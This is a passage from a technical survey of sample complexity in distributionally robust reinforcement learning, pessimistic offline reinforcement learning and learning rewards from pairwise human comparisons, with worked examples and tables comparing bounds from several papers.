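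Shi and colleagues' original bounds for chi-squared matched only when ρ was close to 1. They later improved both in the version of *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* prepared for *Operations Research*. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bounds per state-action pair changed as follows.

| Radius ρ | Original lower and upper bounds | Later lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
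| 0.0001 | 1 million and 100 million | 1 million and 2 million |
| 1 | 6 million and 200 million | 100 million and 201 million |
| 10 | 68,000 and 1.1 billion | 1 billion and 1.3 billion |

At ρ = 10, the original lower bound was below the ordinary requirement of a million, so the robust problem might have been easier than the ordinary one. The later bound shows that it needs about 1,000 times as much data. At very small radii, it was the original upper bound that was misleading. It implied a hundredfold increase for a set so small that the true requirement is at most about double the ordinary one. The largest remaining gap, a factor of about 12, is at radii near 0.01. The later upper bound is

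SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) · ( 1 + (ρ + √ρ)/(1−γ) ),

and the later lower bound is ρSA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) once ρ is at least (1−γ)/4. The bounds for total variation didn't change.

### KL sets and the smallest transition probability

As the section on reweighted data showed, a KL adversary can make very rare outcomes common, and the data required there grew exponentially in 1/ε. The growth is much slower if no possible transition is too rare. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove new upper and lower bounds in terms of p, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment, and compare them with earlier results.

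The table gives several of these bounds as multiples of the ordinary requirement, for S = 1,000, γ = 0.99, p = 1/1,000 and ρ = 1. All the upper bounds are for methods that estimate the transition probabilities and then plan.

| Bound | Multiple of the ordinary requirement | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest upper bound | S · e^(1/(1−γ)) / (1−γ) | 2.7 × 10⁴⁸ |
| An early polynomial upper bound | S / ((1−γ)p²) | 100 billion |
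| Best earlier upper bound | 1 / ((1−γ)p) | 100,000 |
| Upper bound of Wang and colleagues | 1/p + e^ρ/(1−γ) | 1,300 |
| Lower bound of Wang and colleagues | the largest of 1, ρe^ρ/(1−γ) and ρ²(1−γ)/p | 270 |

The likely source of the exponential factor is the formula for the worst case,

min E_Q[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ · log E_P[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λρ }.

When values range from 0 to 100 and λ is 1, the quantity inside the average varies by a factor of e^100, and a crude bound on the error in that average must cover the whole range. The later proofs avoid this by using p, which limits how much the worst case can depend on an outcome missing from the sample.

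Some of the dependence on 1/p is unavoidable. The last term in the lower bound shows that, when ε is small, every method needs at least about ρ²SA/(p(1−γ)²ε²) samples on some problems. At ρ = 1, the lower bound rises from 270 to 10,000 times the ordinary requirement as p falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million. At the smaller p, the upper bound is a million times the ordinary requirement, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain. If p can be arbitrarily small, the exponential growth in 1/ε returns.

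The lower bounds of Wang and colleagues, combined with an earlier lower bound for radii below 1−γ, cover every radius. When the radius ρ is below both p and (1−γ)², their upper bound reduces to the ordinary requirement, so a little KL robustness needs essentially no extra data. When p is at least 1−γ and ρ is at least 1, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

The bounds are furthest apart when p is tiny and the radius is moderate. With γ = 0.99, p = 1/100,000 and ρ = 0.01, the upper bound is about 20,000 times the ordinary requirement, and the lower bound is no higher than that requirement. Wang and colleagues state that the gap never exceeds the larger of 1/(1−γ) and (1−γ)/p, which would be 1,000 here, but their own formulas give a gap of at least about 20,000. A better proof, a better algorithm or a stronger lower bound could close the gap.

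### When the adversary can choose any possible outcome

Moving all the probability onto an outcome that had probability p produces a KL divergence of exactly log(1/p). Once ρ reaches this level, the adversary can always choose the worst next state that has any chance of occurring. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over possible s′ of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

This is *worst-path* reinforcement learning, where the value of a policy is the lowest total reward that could result from following it. This value depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. The learner has to see each possible transition at least once, which takes about SA/p samples in total. Wang and colleagues take this figure and the matching lower bound from earlier work by Deng, Khan and Zou.

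The number of samples needed doesn't depend on ε. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and p = 1/1,000, there are at most 10 million possible transitions, and about 19,000 samples of each state-action pair are enough to see all of them with 95% probability. The learner can then compute the best worst-path policy exactly. The ordinary problem takes about a million samples per pair for ε = 1 and 100 million for ε = 0.1.

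Just below the threshold, the requirement is far higher. For p = 1/1,000 the threshold is 6.91, and as ρ approaches it from below, the lower bound rises to nearly 700,000 times the ordinary requirement for small ε. The repair example shows why the requirement changes so sharply at the threshold. Suppose a repair fails once in 1,000 attempts and a repaired machine never breaks again. At ρ = 6.8, the adversary can lower the chance of success to 0.85%, which makes a broken machine worth 46. If the repair failed 1.1 times in 1,000 instead, the adversary could lower the chance of success to 0.08%, and the machine would be worth 8. The learner therefore needs a precise estimate of the failure rate, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 100,000 trials. At ρ = 6.91, the repair never succeeds in the worst case, so the value is zero for either failure rate and the learner doesn't need the estimate.

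The worst-path objective needs little data because it doesn't depend on how likely each possible outcome is. It gives the same value to a repair that fails once in 1,000 attempts as to one that fails half the time. If every action could lead to disaster, it provides no basis for choosing among them.

### Environments that recover quickly

The hard problems for chi-squared and KL involve a system that can get stuck, such as a machine that stays broken for the rest of the horizon. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Wang and Si (2025), excludes them by assuming the environment mixes quickly. The *mixing time* t is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on the current state, under any policy.

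Chen, Wang and Si prove that about SAt²/((1−γ)²ε²) samples are enough for KL and Cressie–Read sets, which include chi-squared, if the radius is small. With t = 5, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 250,000 per state-action pair, which is less than the million that the ordinary problem needs without the mixing assumption. In environments that mix this quickly, the ordinary problem needs 50,000, because its requirement contains t instead of t². Known lower bounds don't show whether robustness requires the extra factor of t.

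The radius has to be small because a stronger adversary could prevent mixing. A machine that breaks often but is easy to repair mixes quickly under its nominal probabilities, yet it never recovers if the adversary lowers a repair's chance of success from 50% to zero. To rely on the lower figure, a developer would need to know that the system recovers quickly under every policy and that no environment within the radius prevents this.

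## Cautious value estimates in offline reinforcement learning

The last four sections dealt with worst-case objectives, but offline reinforcement learning usually relies on pessimistic estimates. The learner has a fixed log of states, actions and rewards (recorded scores, not comparisons). It subtracts a penalty from each value estimate but still looks for the policy with the highest ordinary value. The penalty can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, though some of the first guarantees for large problems had convergence rates as slow as n^(-1/6), where n is the number of samples.

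### One good action and a hundred lucky ones

Suppose a log holds 10,000 scores for one action, whose true mean is 0.6, and a single score for each of 100 other actions, whose true means are all 0.5. Every score is 0 or 1. A *greedy* learner picks the action with the highest average. The first action's average is close to 0.6, but about half of the others have an average of 1 because their only score was a 1. The greedy learner picks one of these and loses 0.1 in expected score. More data about the first action wouldn't reduce this loss, as in the opening section's example of a single lucky score.

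A pessimistic learner subtracts a Hoeffding margin from each action's average score. To cover all 101 actions at once with 95% confidence, it sets the margin for an action with N scores to √(log(4040)/(2N)). The margin is 0.02 for the first action and 2.04 for each of the others. The first action's lower bound is then about 0.58 and a lucky action's is 1 − 2.04 = −1.04, so the learner picks the first action.

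The same argument works for any log in which every true mean lies within its margin of the estimate. The chosen action has the highest lower bound, so its true mean is at least the best action's lower bound. That bound is at most two margins below the best action's true mean, so the loss is at most twice the best action's margin, or 0.04 here, whatever the other actions' margins are.

The greedy learner could also succeed, but it would need about 300 scores for each inferior action, or about 30,000 in total, to have a 97% chance of not choosing one that scored well by luck.

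The best policy always takes the first action, which makes up 99% of the log, so the coverage ratio C* is 1.01. Older guarantees needed a limit on this ratio for every policy the learner might consider, and the ratio is 10,100 for a policy that always takes one of the rare actions. With pessimism, the log has to cover only one good policy, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance which one.

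### Penalties at every step

In a task with several steps, a lucky estimate also inflates the value of every state that leads to it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, deal with this by *pessimistic value iteration*. Each episode lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner works backwards from the last step and computes

Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a).

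The learner limits each value estimate to the range of possible values and takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. With high probability, the penalty Γ must cover the estimation error at every state and action at once. When the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, Γ is roughly proportional to 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of visits in the log.

Jin and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the loss into parts. Let ι(s, a) be the error at one step, meaning the true expected reward plus the true average of the next state's estimated value, minus Q̂(s, a). For a policy π̂ that is greedy with respect to Q̂,

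loss ≤ (sum of ι along the best policy's path) − (sum of ι along π̂'s path).

The best policy doesn't depend on the log, so luck in the log doesn't steer its path toward overestimates. The learner chose π̂'s path by looking at the estimates, so that path tends to run through the ones that are too high. In the bandit example, the greedy learner's lucky action has ι = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which adds 0.5 to the bound. (The exact formula has a further term, −0.4 here, which is never positive for a greedy policy and brings the total to the actual loss of 0.1.)

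Subtracting the penalty Γ makes ι at least zero everywhere, so the second sum cannot add to the loss. Since ι is at most 2Γ, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. If the environment is deterministic and the log contains 400 visits to each step of a ten-step best path, the sum of 1/√N over those steps, where N is the number of visits, is 0.5, regardless of what else the log contains. The learned policy can therefore outperform the policy that produced the log, as long as that policy followed the best path often enough.

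For large problems, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. If the log covers the best policy, the loss falls as n^(-1/2), where n is the number of episodes. They also prove a lower bound for every method, equal to a constant times the same sum along the best path. The two bounds have the same exponent in n but differ by a factor of about dH. With 100 features and ten steps, that is 1,000 times the error, or a million times the data. Part of the gap comes from statistical dependence between the steps. Using a separate part of the log for each step lowers the factor to about √d·H, but leaves each step with only 1/H of the data.

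### How many episodes a table of states needs

With S states and a separate estimate for each state and action, Li, Shi and colleagues established the optimal requirement in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It is

H³SC* / ε²

episodes, apart from constants and logarithms. With 1,000 states, ten steps, C* = 2 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible return, this comes to 2 million episodes.

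The formula doesn't include the number of actions. That number would matter if the log had to cover every policy, because when a log divides its visits among A actions, at least one policy has a coverage ratio of A or more. With 50 actions, replacing C* = 2 with a ratio of 50 would raise the figure to 50 million.

An earlier guarantee for discounted problems required data that grew as the fifth power of the effective horizon, while the guarantee from Li, Shi and colleagues requires only the third power. At an effective horizon of 100, the difference is a factor of 10,000. The earlier method based its penalties on the largest possible value of the next state. Li, Shi and colleagues based theirs on how much that value varies in the logged data, which is often much less. Because they changed both the algorithm and the proof, their result doesn't show whether the earlier method needs the extra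 data.

That earlier guarantee comes from Rashidinejad and four co-authors, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). Their main finding was that the rate itself depends on who produced the log. For one-step problems with S contexts, such as S kinds of prompt, the loss of the pessimistic learner is of order

√( S(C*−1)/n ) + S/n,

and a lower bound matches this when there are at least two contexts. If C* is 1, every logged action is the best one, so the learner only has to copy. It can go wrong only in contexts missing from the log, whose total probability is at most of order S/n. Once C* − 1 exceeds S/n, the square-root term is the larger of the two.

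The table uses 1,000 contexts and 100,000 logged decisions, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Coverage C* | Loss | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every logged action is the best one) | 0.01 | 2 times |
| 1.01 | 0.02 | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 0.11 | 3.7 times |

If C* is 1.01, the best action makes up at least 99% of the logged actions in every context, so the fast rate holds only for logs from near-perfect experts.

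### When greedy and optimistic rules do as well

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute that pessimism is generally the best rule for offline data. They fix the number of scores for each action and consider every possible set of mean rewards between 0 and 1. Each rule adds α/√N to an action's average score, where N is the number of scores for that action, and picks the action with the highest total. The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, greedy if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive.

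No method can guarantee a loss below order 1/√(smallest N) over this whole class. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule with a moderate α matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor. All three kinds of rule are therefore minimax optimal up to that factor, including the optimistic one, which favours actions because they have little logged data.

This is consistent with the bandit example, where the greedy learner did badly however large the log became. The smallest N in that example is 1, so the guarantee for the greedy rule is a constant larger than any possible loss, and it allows the loss to stay at 0.1 as the log grows.

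The class also contains the reverse problem, in which the 100 rare actions have true means of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The pessimistic learner still picks the first action and loses 0.3, however often the log samples that action. The greedy learner picks one of the rare actions whose score was a 1 and loses nothing. The pessimistic guarantee is too weak to be useful here, because a policy that takes one of the best actions has a coverage ratio of 10,100. Pessimism does better on problems where the log covers a good policy, but it has no advantage across a class that also includes the reverse problems.

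A stricter standard would require one rule to be nearly as good on every problem as the best rule for that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can meet this standard, even with two actions. Favoring one action reduces the loss when that action is better and increases it when the two means are swapped, and the ratio between the two losses grows without limit as data accumulate.

Xiao and colleagues do find one criterion that favours pessimism. It divides a learner's loss by the error that someone who already knew the best action would make in estimating its value. In the original example, the standard error of that estimate is 0.005, so the greedy learner's loss is 20 times as large. With a million scores for the first action, it is 200 times as large. In the reverse problem, the estimate rests on a single score with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same size as the pessimistic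 learner's loss. They prove that the ratio for the pessimistic rule never exceeds order √(log n), while the ratios for greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit.

Statistics alone can't justify this criterion. It gives little weight to large losses when the log contains little data about the best action, which makes sense mainly if competent people produced the log. Simulations in the same paper give some practical support for pessimism. With two actions, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did better on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, the pessimistic rule did best on nearly all of them. These simulations chose the well-sampled actions at random, and a large random set usually includes a good action.

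### Learning without a penalty

A more recent, experimental challenge comes from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026), which drops the penalty and maximizes average performance over the environments that could have produced the log. Its method, NEUBAY, fits 100 models of the environment and draws one at random for each simulated episode. It trains a policy with memory, which can infer during an episode what kind of environment it is in.

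They first illustrate this with a log that covers only one of two actions. The logged action earns a reward half the time, and the policy then acts for 100 rounds. With a large penalty, it takes the known action every time. Without one, it tries the other action for a few rounds and then keeps whichever is better. This loses a little reward when the unknown action is worse and gains much more when it is better. The advantage depends on learning after deployment, so it doesn't apply when the learner chooses only once.

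On robotics benchmarks, NEUBAY came close to the best penalized methods in some cases and fell far behind in others. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
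| D4RL AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the last column covers only methods that also learn a model of the environment. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

The results across datasets roughly fit the theory. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY changed its average score little. On D4RL locomotion, the average was 80.4 with a mild penalty and 57.4 with the largest one. Scores on individual datasets changed much more, and on one of them a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

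NEUBAY is still somewhat cautious, since it ends a simulated episode when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common practice on these benchmarks, and they say the methods they compare against do the same, but a learner with only a log couldn't do it. The experiments compare methods on datasets of fixed size, so they don't show how much a penalty reduces or increases the amount of data needed.

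### Slow rates in large state spaces

A separate estimate for each state is useless when almost every state is new, as with text. The learner instead picks a value function from a class of candidates, such as the functions a given neural network can represent. Guarantees then depend on what the class contains. *Realizability* means that the class contains the correct value function. *Completeness* means that putting any candidate into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function that is also in the class. Completeness is a much stronger condition, and enlarging the class can break it.

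Completeness helps the learner correct for noise when testing a candidate function. A natural test is to measure the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on logged transitions. Because the next state is random, this squared difference is large even for the correct function. With a complete class, the learner can fit the right-hand side, measure how much of the squared difference is noise, and subtract it.

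Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this test to define a pessimistic value. For each policy, they keep every candidate function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the log and take the lowest value any of them gives the starting state. They choose the policy for which this value is highest. The loss falls as n^(-1/2) if the class is complete and the log covers a good policy. In the linear case with few actions, the method needs fewer samples than Jin and colleagues' guarantee by a factor of about d. But the search over all policies is too large to compute.

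The practical version replaces the search with T rounds of gradual improvement, and its error bound shrinks only as n^(-1/5). This exponent comes from two features of the analysis.

The practical version adds λ times the Bellman error to a candidate's value, whereas the exact version excluded candidates with large errors. A large λ keeps the squared Bellman error to about 1/λ, so the error in the value is about 1/√λ. But λ also multiplies the noise in the measured Bellman error, which is of order 1/n, and this adds an error of order λ/n. The two errors balance when λ = n^(2/3), which gives an error of n^(-1/3).

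The other is that the policy after T rounds depends on T different functions, and the proof allows for every combination of them. This raises the statistical error to (T/n)^(1/3). Stopping after T rounds also leaves an optimization error of 1/√T. The best choice, T = n^(2/5), balances the two errors and gives a rate of n^(-1/5). Xie and colleagues call this way of counting policies conservative. With linear functions, the policies all have the same simple form, so the statistical error no longer depends on T, and the guarantee for the same algorithm improves to n^(-1/3). *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), also reaches n^(-1/3) with a penalty of this kind.

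Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023) removed this slowdown in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method replaces the squared Bellman error used in earlier methods with an average Bellman error, weighted toward the transitions that a target policy would visit. Noise cancels in an average, and this average bounds the error in the value without a square root. The penalty's coefficient therefore doesn't have to grow with n, and the guaranteed error bound shrinks as n^(-1/2). However, the learner needs a second class of functions that contains suitable weights for the transitions.

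### One slow rate with two causes

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, had used such weights to avoid assuming completeness. A weight w(s, a) is how often a policy visits a state and action, divided by how often that pair appears in the log. Their method searches for the best weights and values together, with a penalty of strength α on policies whose visit frequencies differ from those in the log. The function classes need to contain only a correct value function and a correct weight function for the penalized problem. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this penalty is not part of the goal, so any bias it introduces counts as error.

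The guarantee requires order 1/ε⁴ samples to come within ε of the best policy for the penalized problem, and order 1/ε⁶ for the best policy overall. In the second case, the error with n samples shrinks as n^(-1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the data. This rate comes from a bound of the form α + 1/(α^(1/2) n^(1/4)), where the first term is the bias from the penalty. The bound is smallest when α is of order n^(-1/6).

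Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, traced the source of the slow rate. They began with bandits, where multiplying each action's weight by its frequency in the log should give the policy's probabilities, which add up to 1. Without a penalty, the method can choose weights that make this total close to zero. Turning the weights into a policy requires dividing by the total, which magnifies small errors, and the method can then lose 1/6 with constant probability for any sample size n.

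The penalty prevents this. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that an α of order n^(-1/2) is enough to keep the total away from zero, and that the loss then falls as n^(-1/2). The n^(-1/6) rate for bandits therefore came only from the method of proof.

With several contexts, the weights have to add up to 1 in each context separately. An α small enough to avoid serious bias is then too small to enforce this in the contexts where it matters. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for every choice of α, some problem makes the loss shrink more slowly than n^(-1/2). The algorithm itself causes this slower rate. They fix it by replacing the penalty with the squared difference between each total and 1, a technique from optimization called the *augmented Lagrangian*. This term is zero for the correct weights, so it introduces no bias, and the rate is n^(-1/2) again.

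The faster rate has drawbacks that the exponent doesn't show. In bandits, the new bound on the loss grows as C*², while the bound for subtracting a confidence margin grows as √C*. At C* = 10, the new bound requires about 1,000 times as much data for the same accuracy. In tasks with several steps, the correct totals also depend on how the environment behaves. The method searches another class of functions to estimate how far the weights are from these totals, and it underestimates the distance if that class is too limited. One version also needs a class of environment models that contains the true one. Zhan and colleagues had avoided that condition because it is stronger than completeness.

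Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) also reached a rate of n^(-1/2) in *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*. They impose the requirement on the weights as an explicit constraint and use no penalty.

| Method | Guaranteed rate | Data needed to halve the error | Main condition on the function classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, exact search | n^(-1/2) | 4 times | Complete value class |
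| Xie and colleagues, practical version | n^(-1/5), or n^(-1/3) if linear | 32 times, or 8 | Complete value class |
| Zhan and colleagues | n^(-1/6) | 64 times | Correct values and weights for the penalized problem |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | n^(-1/2) | 4 times | Correct values and weights, and a class that detects invalid weights |

### When coverage and a correct class are not enough

All the methods in the table assume something beyond good coverage and a function class that contains the correct values. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) that some further assumption is necessary. Without one, the data needed can grow as a power of the number of states, even if the log covers every policy and the class contains every policy's value function.

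For example, a learner might face a choice between a safe action worth 3/8 and a risky one. There are a trillion intermediate states, and the risky action can lead only to some of them, called the reachable ones. Each intermediate state leads to a win worth 1, a loss worth 0, or a third ending that no policy can reach and whose reward never appears in the log. There are two possible worlds.

| | World A | World B |
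|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| What follows a reachable state | Win 1/2, loss 1/2 | Win 1/4, loss 3/4 |
| What follows an unreachable state | Third ending | Win 1/4, third ending 3/4 |
| Reward for the third ending | 1/2 | 0 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The log records separate transitions. It has 10,000 uses of the risky action, each with the state that followed, and 10,000 transitions out of randomly chosen intermediate states. In both worlds, 25% of the transitions out of intermediate states end in a win, 25% in a loss and 50% in the third ending.

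The learner could tell the worlds apart by looking at what happens after states known to follow the risky action, but only if the same state appears in both parts of the log. With a trillion states, the chance that any intermediate state appears twice is below one in 1,000. The log therefore looks the same in either world, and any rule for choosing has an expected loss of at least about 1/16 in one of them. Pessimism would choose the safe action, which loses 1/8 in world A.

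The value class in this example contains two functions, one for each world, and the log covers every reachable state. But the class isn't complete, because putting world B's function into world A's Bellman equation gives a result that differs between reachable and unreachable states and is therefore outside the class.

The lower bound also applies to methods based on weights. The correct weights are zero on the unreachable states, so a class certain to contain them needs a separate function for every possible set of reachable states. The sample size in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of functions, and here that logarithm would be about 700 billion. Zhan and colleagues say this is why their result doesn't contradict the lower bound.

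If the learner could act, it could identify the right world more than 95% of the time by taking the risky action about 50 times and counting the wins. A log that kept complete episodes after the risky action would work just as well.

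## Cautious reward estimates from human comparisons

The logs in the previous section recorded a score for each action, whereas human comparisons reveal only differences in reward. A learner can still make pessimistic estimates from comparisons, but it has to measure rewards relative to a baseline response. It may also need far more data when some responses are much better than others.

### A confidence region for the reward

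Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with d features and unknown weights θ. *Maximum likelihood* picks the weights θ̂ that make the recorded answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that with probability at least 1−δ the true weights satisfy

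√( average over i of [ (θ − θ̂)·x_i ]² ) ≤ C·√( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ),

where x_i is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, C is a constant, and γ depends on the range of possible rewards. The left side measures how much θ and θ̂ typically disagree about the reward gaps in the compared pairs. The region of weights that satisfy the inequality is therefore narrow in directions that the comparisons tested often and wide in the others.

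For each policy, the pessimistic learner computes the lowest average reward, relative to the baseline, under any weights in the region. It then chooses the policy with the highest minimum. Each minimum equals the fitted reward minus a penalty, which grows as the compared pairs cover the feature difference between the policy and the baseline less well. The region shrinks as data accumulate, so the minimum is a pessimistic estimate of an average-case target.

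### Four responses

Zhu and colleagues use a four-response problem to show what the penalty prevents. It resembles the bandit in the previous section, but the data are comparisons. The features of a1, a2, a3 and a4 are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), omitting a third feature that is zero for every response. The true weights are −1 and 0.1. The data contain n−1 comparisons of a1 with a2 and one comparison of a2 with a3.

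Since a1 and a2 differ only in the second feature, the n−1 comparisons between them determine only the second weight. The estimate of the first weight depends entirely on the one remaining comparison, between a2 and a3. The reward of a2 is 1 lower than that of a3, but a2 still has a 27% chance of winning. If a2 wins, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is the largest value that the limits on the weights allow. The table shows the result for 10,000 comparisons of a1 with a2, assuming the second weight is estimated exactly.

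| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Fitted reward minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.1 |
| a2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −3.2 |
| a3 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The greedy policy chooses a1 and loses 1.0. More comparisons of a1 with a2 would only improve the estimate of the second weight, which was already accurate. The greedy policy's expected loss therefore stays near 0.27 however large n becomes, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The pessimistic learner chooses a4, and its guaranteed loss falls as n^(-1/2). Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss of every method. This bound matches the pessimistic guarantee in n, in the number of features and in how well the data cover the best policy, but it doesn't contain the factor γ.

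The choice of baseline matters here. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data, which in this example belongs to a2. The only alternative that has been well tested against a2 is a1, which is reliably better by 0.1. The pessimistic learner would then choose a1 and lose 1.0, just like the greedy one. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it is useful only when the data link the best response to the baseline.

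The greedy policy fails because the share of comparisons that involve a3 shrinks as n grows. If that share stayed at 1%, a dataset of 10,000 would contain 100 comparisons of a2 with a3, and a2 would win half of them in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such datasets. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves more generally that greedy training reaches an expected loss of ε with a number of samples proportional to log(1/ε), provided that the reference policy generates the logged responses and a fixed class of reward models meets further conditions. Because the class is fixed in advance, the constants can be large if good responses are rare or nearly tied.

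Both results assume a class of rewards much simpler than a neural network trained end to end. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

### Near-certain answers

As the opening section showed, the standard error of a reward gap after n comparisons is about 1/√(n·p(1−p)), where p is the chance that the better response wins. The information from each comparison is therefore p(1−p), which is small when one response is almost certain to win.

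| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 2,214 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 40,543 |

The last column grows roughly as e^gap, so a gap of 10 would require 2.2 million comparisons. The factor γ in Zhu and colleagues' bound is the information at the largest gap they allow. Their lemma sets that gap equal to the limit on a single response's reward, but the proof works only if the gap is set to twice that limit, because one response can be at the top of the range and the other at the bottom.

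The radius of the region is proportional to 1/γ, so the required sample size is proportional to 1/γ². For a largest gap of 6, this multiplies the data required by about 164,000. Much of this factor comes from the proof, which assumes the noise in each answer is as large as possible. A nearly certain answer carries little information but also little noise. The standard large-sample theory of maximum likelihood accounts for this and gives a factor of 1/γ, or 405.

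### Is the exponential factor necessary?

Choosing well doesn't usually require knowing a large gap precisely. If one response beats another 99.75% of the time, a few comparisons are enough to choose between them. Choosing is harder when people have compared two good responses only with a bad one, and not with each other.

Suppose a bad response has reward 0 and two good ones have rewards 6 and 7. The good ones beat the bad one 99.75% and 99.91% of the time. Detecting the difference between those win rates at two standard errors takes about 5,500 comparisons for each good response, or 11,000 in total. If people compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

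In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this to remove the exponential factor when the learner can request new comparisons. They argue that the factor reflects a real weakness of earlier algorithms. Several of these kept comparing the latest policy's responses with those of the reference policy, but once the latest policy nearly always wins, such comparisons no longer show how to improve it. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, compares new responses with those of a fixed opponent for a while, then makes the resulting policy the next opponent. Each new opponent earns at least a constant amount more reward than the last, so about R rounds are enough if rewards span a range of R.

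Their guarantee requires on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features in a linear model of the preference probabilities. At R = 6, R⁷ is about 280,000, while e^R is only 403. R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21, and smaller than e^(2R) when R exceeds about 6.6. The theorem therefore shows that an online learner can avoid exponential growth in R, but it doesn't guarantee savings at moderate reward ranges.

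The experiments showed small gains. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO. In a separate test with DPO, drawing both responses from the latest policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the reference model after the third round, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the reference policy.

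*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for fixed datasets, every known method that uses only comparisons has an exponential factor, and that Das and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that this factor is unavoidable. A small example supports the conjecture. Suppose there are two good responses and one bad one, and the reference policy generates both responses in each pair, producing each good response once in 400 draws. The two good responses are then compared directly in only one of every 80,000 pairs. If their rewards are 1 and 2, finding the better one takes about 11,000 comparisons, and nearly all the useful ones are between a good response and the bad one. If their rewards are 6 and 7, it takes more than half a million. No algorithm can recover information that the comparisons don't contain. But if each good response made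 up a quarter of the draws, one pair in eight would compare them directly, and about 120 comparisons would be enough for rewards of 6 and 7.

Poor coverage alone can also make the number of samples needed grow exponentially. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier lower bounds in which the starting policy is unlikely to produce the best response even once. The number of samples needed is then roughly the coverage of the target policy, which can grow exponentially in 1/β. This applies even to online learners, and would even if every comparison were highly informative.

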